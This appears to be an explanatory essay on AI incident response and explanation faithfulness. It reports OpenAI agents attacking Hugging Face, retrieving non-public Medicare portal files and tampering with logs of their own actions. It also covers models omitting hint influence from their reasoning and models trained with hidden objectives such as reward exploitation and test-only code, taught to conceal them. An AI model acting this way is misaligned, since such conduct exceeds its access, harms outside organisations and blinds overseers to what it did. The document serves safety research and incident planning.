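According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post the same day, the company wrote that they "should" have. "Could" leaves open whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on 27 June. The importance of an alert is much easier to see in a later timeline than when the alert arrives among other work.

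OpenAI learned part of what had happened from outsiders. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI got in touch again to ask for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

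OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July were not running on these tests. The company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well they would detect an unfamiliar problem.

### The Medicare portal

The break-in led OpenAI to search its past records, where it found another failure. On 18 June, US time, an agent researching medical spending had retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

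Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the days between the access and OpenAI's email to the agency. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency. Better detection could have shortened the first delay, but the second lasted until somebody at OpenAI decided to write to the agency.

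OpenAI had sent the warning to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day and which also received hoaxes. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate national cyber security. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay. But he also said that investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

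At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). Delaying publication can be justified because an announcement might point other attackers to a weakness that its owner hasn't fixed. OpenAI's framework for public reports allows slower publication when an incident affects somebody else. Warning the owner privately carries much less of that risk, and the owner may need the warning to fix the weakness.

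### What to decide beforehand

Nobody can stop a system they don't know about, so a plan should start with an inventory of every learning system and agent in use, listing its version, the data and tools it can reach, and how to switch it off. The inventory should include old code that can still run, since such code caused Knight's trading losses.

Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA que não controlam* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at American organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Six in ten agreed that IT had not formally approved most of the AI agents their organisations used. Workato commissioned the survey and has an interest in this result because it sells software for controlling agents.

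Each system also needs a named owner whom people can reach when something looks wrong. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and Britain did not know whom to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 of them. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

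Some of these answers may be guesses. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Bloomberg, adds that only 17% of the managers let AI act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. The others used it for drafts and suggestions or required approval before it acted. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that senior leaders he asked about responsibility most often answered that they had never thought about it.

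The IT executives in Workato's survey were more certain. Three in four believed that IT leaders would take the blame if an agent broke company rules, exposed data or harmed a customer. If both surveys are roughly right, many IT leaders expect to answer for agents they never approved, while managers elsewhere in the company disagree about who is responsible for them. If a company names an owner in advance, anyone who sees a strange message knows where to send it, though this doesn't settle who would lose a lawsuit.

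The owner will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so the person on call needs authority to stop the system without asking. A rough rule is to pause it when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *H* is the extra harm from letting the system run during the investigation, and *C* is the cost of pausing. If a pause costs $10,000 and the extra harm would be $2 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5%. In practice nobody knows *p* exactly, and an engineer may worry more about explaining an unnecessary pause than about letting a test continue.

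OpenAI's new rules address this by making a pause the default. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rules also set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A pause after 30 minutes would have been quick enough in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but at Knight a wait that long would have cost about $300 million. A system that can do so much damage in half an hour needs an automatic limit that stops it while people investigate.

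Before anyone can use that authority, the right alerts have to reach them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests setting the level of monitoring by how serious a failure could be, how easily people could reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that schedules meetings in a test environment needs little monitoring, but one that moves money, remembers past sessions and chooses its own tools needs automatic checks that can halt it or call a person. The report also warns that badly tuned monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive it. At Knight, sending one message to somebody who knew what the old function was would probably have been more useful than turning the 97 emails into urgent alarms.

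A company can judge those factors before it switches an agent on, but the OpenAI case suggests another reason to escalate. One team may see an agent leave a strange note and reasonably treat it as a curiosity. If another team sees agents exchanging notes a month later, somebody senior should hear about both. They are much more likely to hear if all teams log these sightings in the same place and one person reads the log.

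Repairs can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI's rebuild of its damaged service in July cleared the agents' message board. A plan should tell staff to stop any continuing harm first, then copy the logs, model version and affected data before changing anything else. They must keep the copies where the agents can't reach them. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped to investigate, told Forlini that OpenAI's agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Investigators still received about 1,300 agent transcripts.

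The plan should also list whom to tell, how soon and at what address. The people affected may have no other way to find out that a message or decision was wrong. According to Entrepreneur, Leeron Walter of the employee-monitoring company Teramind described an American retailer whose AI system sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Fixing the system wouldn't help a customer who still believed her order was cancelled. Walter didn't name the retailer, so outsiders can't easily check the story.

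More than a third of the executives in Workato's survey thought their organisation would try to deal with a serious incident quietly. Legal reporting duties cover only some incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face never went on the market.

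A written plan isn't much protection if nobody has practised it. OpenAI describes its new rules as strengthening an existing incident response plan, so it apparently had one when its staff missed the earlier signs. A rehearsal can show how long an on-call engineer takes to find a system's owner and disconnect the system. To practise for an unnoticed failure, organisers could plant a harmless error without telling staff and see how long anyone takes to report it.

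Rehearsals can go wrong too. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's controls but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for responding so narrowly to earlier incidents.

### Does this excuse weak prevention?

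Critics of this approach worry that a company with a good response plan will release systems it should have held back, or fund crisis teams with money it should have spent on testing. Knight's case gives them some support. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole loss, and it would have cost far less than any response.

But Knight didn't know beforehand that this was the check it lacked. It had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the SEC's rule for brokers with direct access to the market. The SEC faulted it both for failing to prevent mistaken orders and for having no guidance on responding to them. At least in the SEC's view, a broker had to do both jobs. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under that rule.

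Working out a response can also show how much prevention a system needs. Suppose a company needs *T* hours to notice and stop a failure, and could put things right for at most *L* customers. If each message might harm one customer, its agent should send no more than

*L* / *T*

messages an hour. The retailer's system sent more than 3,000 an hour. If that retailer needed two hours to notice and stop the messages, and could properly help 1,000 customers, the limit should have been 500 an hour. A cap of this kind is a preventive control, though the company can't set it sensibly without knowing how fast it can respond.

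For an undetected failure, *T* could be much longer. If *T* is eight weeks, or 1,344 hours, the same company could let the agent send less than one message an hour, which would make it nearly useless. The company would have to find failures faster, have somebody check messages before they go out, or give the work to people. If a mistake would do irreversible harm, *L* is zero and no response is fast enough. In that case the agent shouldn't have the job, which is close to what Perrow said about nuclear power.

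## Do explanations describe what the model did?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two and write a short story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 attempts. The researchers concluded that the show's position affected the choice more than its fame did.

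An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what caused the output. The remark about the show's popularity sounded sensible and may have been partly true, but anyone who believed it would have expected the model to choose the show wherever it appeared on the list.

Usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's output, so researchers can't compare an explanation with it. Instead, they work out what the explanation implies, change something, and see whether the model behaves accordingly. They can change the input, the model's weights or, with a language model, the written reasoning.

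### Saliency maps and rankings

A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In one of the early tests of these maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change too. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same.

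Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a classifier. A map can therefore look convincing because it follows the bird's outline, regardless of what the network used to recognise the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests. So a method that fails with one set of images may work with another, and a map that changes with the model's weights can still highlight the wrong part of an image.

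Methods that rank the facts in a case by importance often contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven facts per defendant. In ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions for several defendants. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between methods. They also asked practitioners how they settled such disagreements. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know.

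Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. But a lender with six rankings to choose from can pick the one that looks best in court.

Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of facts by their importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete when the facts are correlated. Suppose income and tax paid rise and fall together. One version of a loan model might rely on income, and a retrained version that is equally accurate might rely on tax. A ranking that stays the same after retraining is then wrong about one of the versions, so a faithful ranking has to change. A method can avoid this by not ranking either fact above the other, but then the ranking is incomplete.

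### Two models with the same explanation

Even a correctly calculated Shapley value may not answer the question a user has in mind. In this invented example, two lending models use only the applicant's debt, and the four amounts are equally common:

| Debt | Refusal risk, model A | Refusal risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $2,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| $3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $4,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

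When a model uses only one fact about an applicant, that fact's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Models A and B both have an average prediction of 0.40 and both predict a risk of 0.50 for an applicant who owes $3,000, so the value is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 under either model. If she pays off $1,000, her predicted risk falls to 0.20 under model A but rises to 0.80 under model B, so the right advice is opposite even though the explanation is the same.

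Model B is an odd lending rule, but a neural network can learn a curve like that. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a general version of the problem affects any method that, like SHAP, meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if the facts don't interact, each fact's share must be what it would be if that fact were considered alone.

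Suppose someone uses the shares to judge whether paying off debt would help. Let *s* be the chance of saying yes when it would help, and *t* the chance of saying no when it wouldn't. Somebody who ignores the shares and says yes at random with probability *p* has

*s* + *t* = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

No rule for reading the shares can guarantee a higher total for every model that is flexible enough, which includes most neural networks.

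This guarantee covers only the worst case, and a real lender's model may behave as sensibly as model A. It also doesn't apply to simple models such as a weighted sum. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods could mislead on eight standard datasets. They propose instead defining the question exactly and then running the model many times on altered inputs, though the applicant's question about her debt takes only one extra run.

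### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

A chain of thought is different because the model may use it to reach the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by inserting a mistake into the reasoning, letting the model continue from there, and measuring how often the final answer changes. If the answer seldom changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the results varied a lot between tasks.

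In the best-known tests, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably mattered, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. According to Young, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models followed such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

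Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that stores only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

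These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as admitting the hint's influence. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They argue that written reasoning must leave things out, because it compresses a huge calculation into a few sentences, and that an incomplete account can still be faithful in what it includes. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

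Given 16 attempts, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but the repeated attempts are less reassuring than they seem. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An investigator studying an agent's past action has only one chain of thought, the one the agent wrote before it acted. If that omits the main cause, calling it incomplete rather than unfaithful doesn't help her much.

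Partial reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can reveal dangerous plans without matching the model's internal calculation. This is a lower standard, but OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor suggests that newer models may be less able to meet it. The 25% and 39% figures are historical and are weak evidence about today's models. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor has less to read, even if the remaining text is accurate.

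### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

Tools that read a model's activations might recover what its written explanation omits. To test these tools, researchers can give a model a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to find it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they know the right answer.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and points out that such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. With four teams and one model, the game also couldn't show which tools helped the teams succeed.

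Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They started from Meta's public model Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours to train into it, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents describing it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

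The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

Several of the tools did not need access to the model's internals. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and lets the target continue. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and with text completion it continues raw text. The researchers also built assisted versions, in which another model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

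| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

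The investigator agent caused part of the problem. It never used the unassisted text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it investigated the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Changing the activations to encourage honesty made target models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

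But the same tools sometimes greatly improved the investigator's success rate. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. In the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, neither of which involves looking inside the model.

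### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

An organisation investigating an error usually faces the reverse problem. It can see what the system did and wants to know why, and nobody planted the cause. Karvonen and colleagues built a procedure for collecting such cases, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
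2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in several ways, collect new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge assess whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

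The names had misled the model, and further edits supported this. The model was wrong about 57% of the time with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits. Adding a comment that explained what "max" and "min" really did still left it wrong about 73% of the time. A programmer who knew the names were misleading the model could fix the errors by choosing better ones.

Each experiment can also be turned into a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the inputs would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues gave such questions to Claude Opus 4.8, along with the original conversation. They counted the correct answer as yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. Opus could answer from the conversation alone, or it could first make up to five calls to a tool that read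 Gemma's activations. The tools were activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. If a tool reveals why Gemma behaved as it did, Opus should predict better with it.

The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models making the predictions. They scored all three by AUC, here the chance of rating a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. The results for 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

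| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any model's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. More tool calls, more activations and a night of automatic tuning by another model didn't help. The tools also failed on a smaller target model. Karvonen also led the earlier work on activation oracles, and all three of his co-authors helped to develop natural-language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

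The tools improved some predictions and worsened others, with little net effect. In one case where the prediction got worse, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch and filled in "xqc", a well-known streamer, though the user hadn't mentioned any channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led Opus to think Gemma had chosen one. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed that "xqc" appeared only in that setting and had predicted correctly.

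The outputs generally mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions that Opus requested stated the causal link in only three.

Karvonen and colleagues also question some of the successes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for natural-language autoencoders. They described four of those cases, without the causes, to two older Claude models that couldn't have read about them in training. For the misreported tool result, both models' first guess at the cause was correct in all ten attempts. For the replies in Russian, one model's first guess was correct in nine attempts and the other's in three. Suggesting a plausible cause may therefore be relatively easy. A tool is more valuable if it can identify which of several plausible causes is real, which is close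 to what CHIVE measures.

Asking the model to explain itself is not clearly better. In one study, researchers trained a small model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and its predictions improved greatly. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted that behaviour just as well, so the improvement was no evidence that the first model had special knowledge about itself.

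Running the experiments was more reliable than any of these explanations. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. A company could investigate an error the same way if it had kept the exact prompt and could still run the same version of the model. To investigate an agent's error, the company would also need a safe copy of the systems the agent acts on, which might cost far more.

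### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

Training a model to do one odd thing leaves traces in its calculations. If researchers have taught a model to keep a word secret, for example, that word may be active even during a conversation that never mentions it. An investigator can look for concepts that seem unrelated to the conversation and follow them up.

Natural behaviour usually offers no such clue. The cause of the randomNum mistake was already in the prompt. Any good reading of Gemma's activations would find "max" and "min" along with the animation, the arithmetic and everything else, but it wouldn't show which of them caused the mistake. The mixed results in *AuditBench* suggest that the traces depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, so success on one kind of planted model may not carry over even to another kind.

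CHIVE allowed the tools only to read activations. A researcher who can also change activations might establish a cause directly, but allowing this in the test would have come too close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. CHIVE also did not test attribution graphs, which might supply the missing connection.

It also includes only causes that someone can find by editing a prompt. Laboratories most want to look inside a model when editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, for instance when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a tool that fails where people can check it deserves less trust where they can't. That seems fair for the three tools they tried, though a tool might be better at detecting suspicion than at explaining a coding mistake.

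The study also included only behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of responses, because rarer behaviour is difficult to measure by rerunning a prompt 30 times. This method could not be used to study an agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks.

A more decisive test would use faults that arose in ordinary training and whose causes researchers could confirm without the tools. With the Russian replies, for instance, a developer could remove the suspected examples from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the replies stopped. After confirming the causes of several dozen faults this way, the developer could give the faults to two groups of investigators with equal budgets. Both groups could rerun the model on edited prompts, but only one could also read and change its activations.

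If the group with the extra tools identified the faulty data more often across several models, that would be good evidence that the tools show what the models did. If it did no better, even with attribution graphs, there would be little reason to pay for such tools after an error. Most developers keep their training data private, but outsiders could start with AI2's OLMo models, whose training data, code and weights are public.

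## Do explanations help people catch errors?

A loan officer could be given an accurate explanation of a model's score and still approve a bad loan, because she might not read it or might not know which part should worry her. People can also reject a wrong output without knowing what caused it. For example, a teacher can find the mistake in a pupil's proof without knowing what the pupil was thinking.

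Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's wrong output. They usually measure it as

overreliance = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown.

In a typical experiment, the researchers know the right answers, arrange for the system to be wrong on some questions, and randomly choose which participants see explanations. A participant who follows three of six wrong suggestions has an overreliance of 50%. Some of that agreement may be chance, since a person guessing between two answers would agree with about half of the wrong suggestions.

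A good experiment also counts how often people reject correct suggestions, because someone who rejects everything shows no overreliance. It needs to include wrong suggestions too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would have looked like an improvement.

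### A readable model and a third bathroom

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see the whole model, which might be expected to help more than any other explanation. They asked 1,250 people to estimate apartment prices in New York. Most had help from a model that added up a few facts about each apartment. Some of them saw the formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 to the price, and others saw only the predictions. The formula used either two facts or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

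People who saw the model's formula, which used two facts about each apartment, were better at guessing what the model would predict. But one test apartment had three bathrooms and only one bedroom, and the model overpriced it because the formula did not account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

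The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment with 800 people, they showed some participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, the formula made no significant difference. The formula also did no harm in an experiment where people estimated every price before they saw the model.

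This is a problem for Rudin's view, because the formula was completely faithful. However, the participants were members of the public who saw only a couple of dozen apartments, and a professional valuer might learn the formula's weaknesses. Its readability did help the researchers, who could invent the three-bathroom apartment because they had noticed how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms. Caruana's team also found the asthma rule by studying a model rather than approving its outputs one at a time.

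### Explanations that make people agree

In many earlier studies, people decided more accurately when an AI system explained its suggestions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

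Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME usually provided the explanation by highlighting the most influential words. For logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument, partly from a textbook.

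On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

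Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and the researchers suggest that people became careful after seeing the AI make a few obvious mistakes.

The team also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but they still had to find the right answer when they doubted the AI's, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

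### Clinicians and biased models

Experts might be expected to do better than people recruited online. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

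On two cases without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. Three of these came from an ordinary model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Their accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline by these percentage points:

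| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map that contained a clue to the AI's error. It highlighted the patient's bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

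With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The clinicians were judging written cases, whereas a doctor on a ward could have ordered another test.

Heat maps also added little in a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, counts this study among the more reliable ones.

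### When checking is cheap

Explanations may still help people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

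Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50, which are slow to solve by eye. When the researchers instead wrote the same route as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with the suggested exit alone. When they turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

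Money also made a difference. In an experiment with 114 people, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A simplified version of the theory is that people check when

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *v* is the value of correcting it, and *c* is the cost of checking. If one suggestion in five is wrong, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. A highlighted route works by reducing *c*.

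The route through the maze is an unusual explanation because anybody can check it against the walls, and it would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit in a different way. A heat map can't be checked this way, because it shows which parts of an X-ray influenced the model, not whether the patient has pneumonia. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, but a real system might give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

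An explanation can also help by making people reconsider. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), a study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, found cases where the readers and the AI were both wrong, but the readers changed to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation.

### Making people think first

Instead of making checking easier, a designer can make it harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. These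 were the results for identifying the ingredient:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Explanation after a delay, a first answer or a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overreliance | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs that slowed people down reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better if they had never seen its suggestion. Every version with AI also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on having an explanation to think about and how much came from the extra thinking alone.

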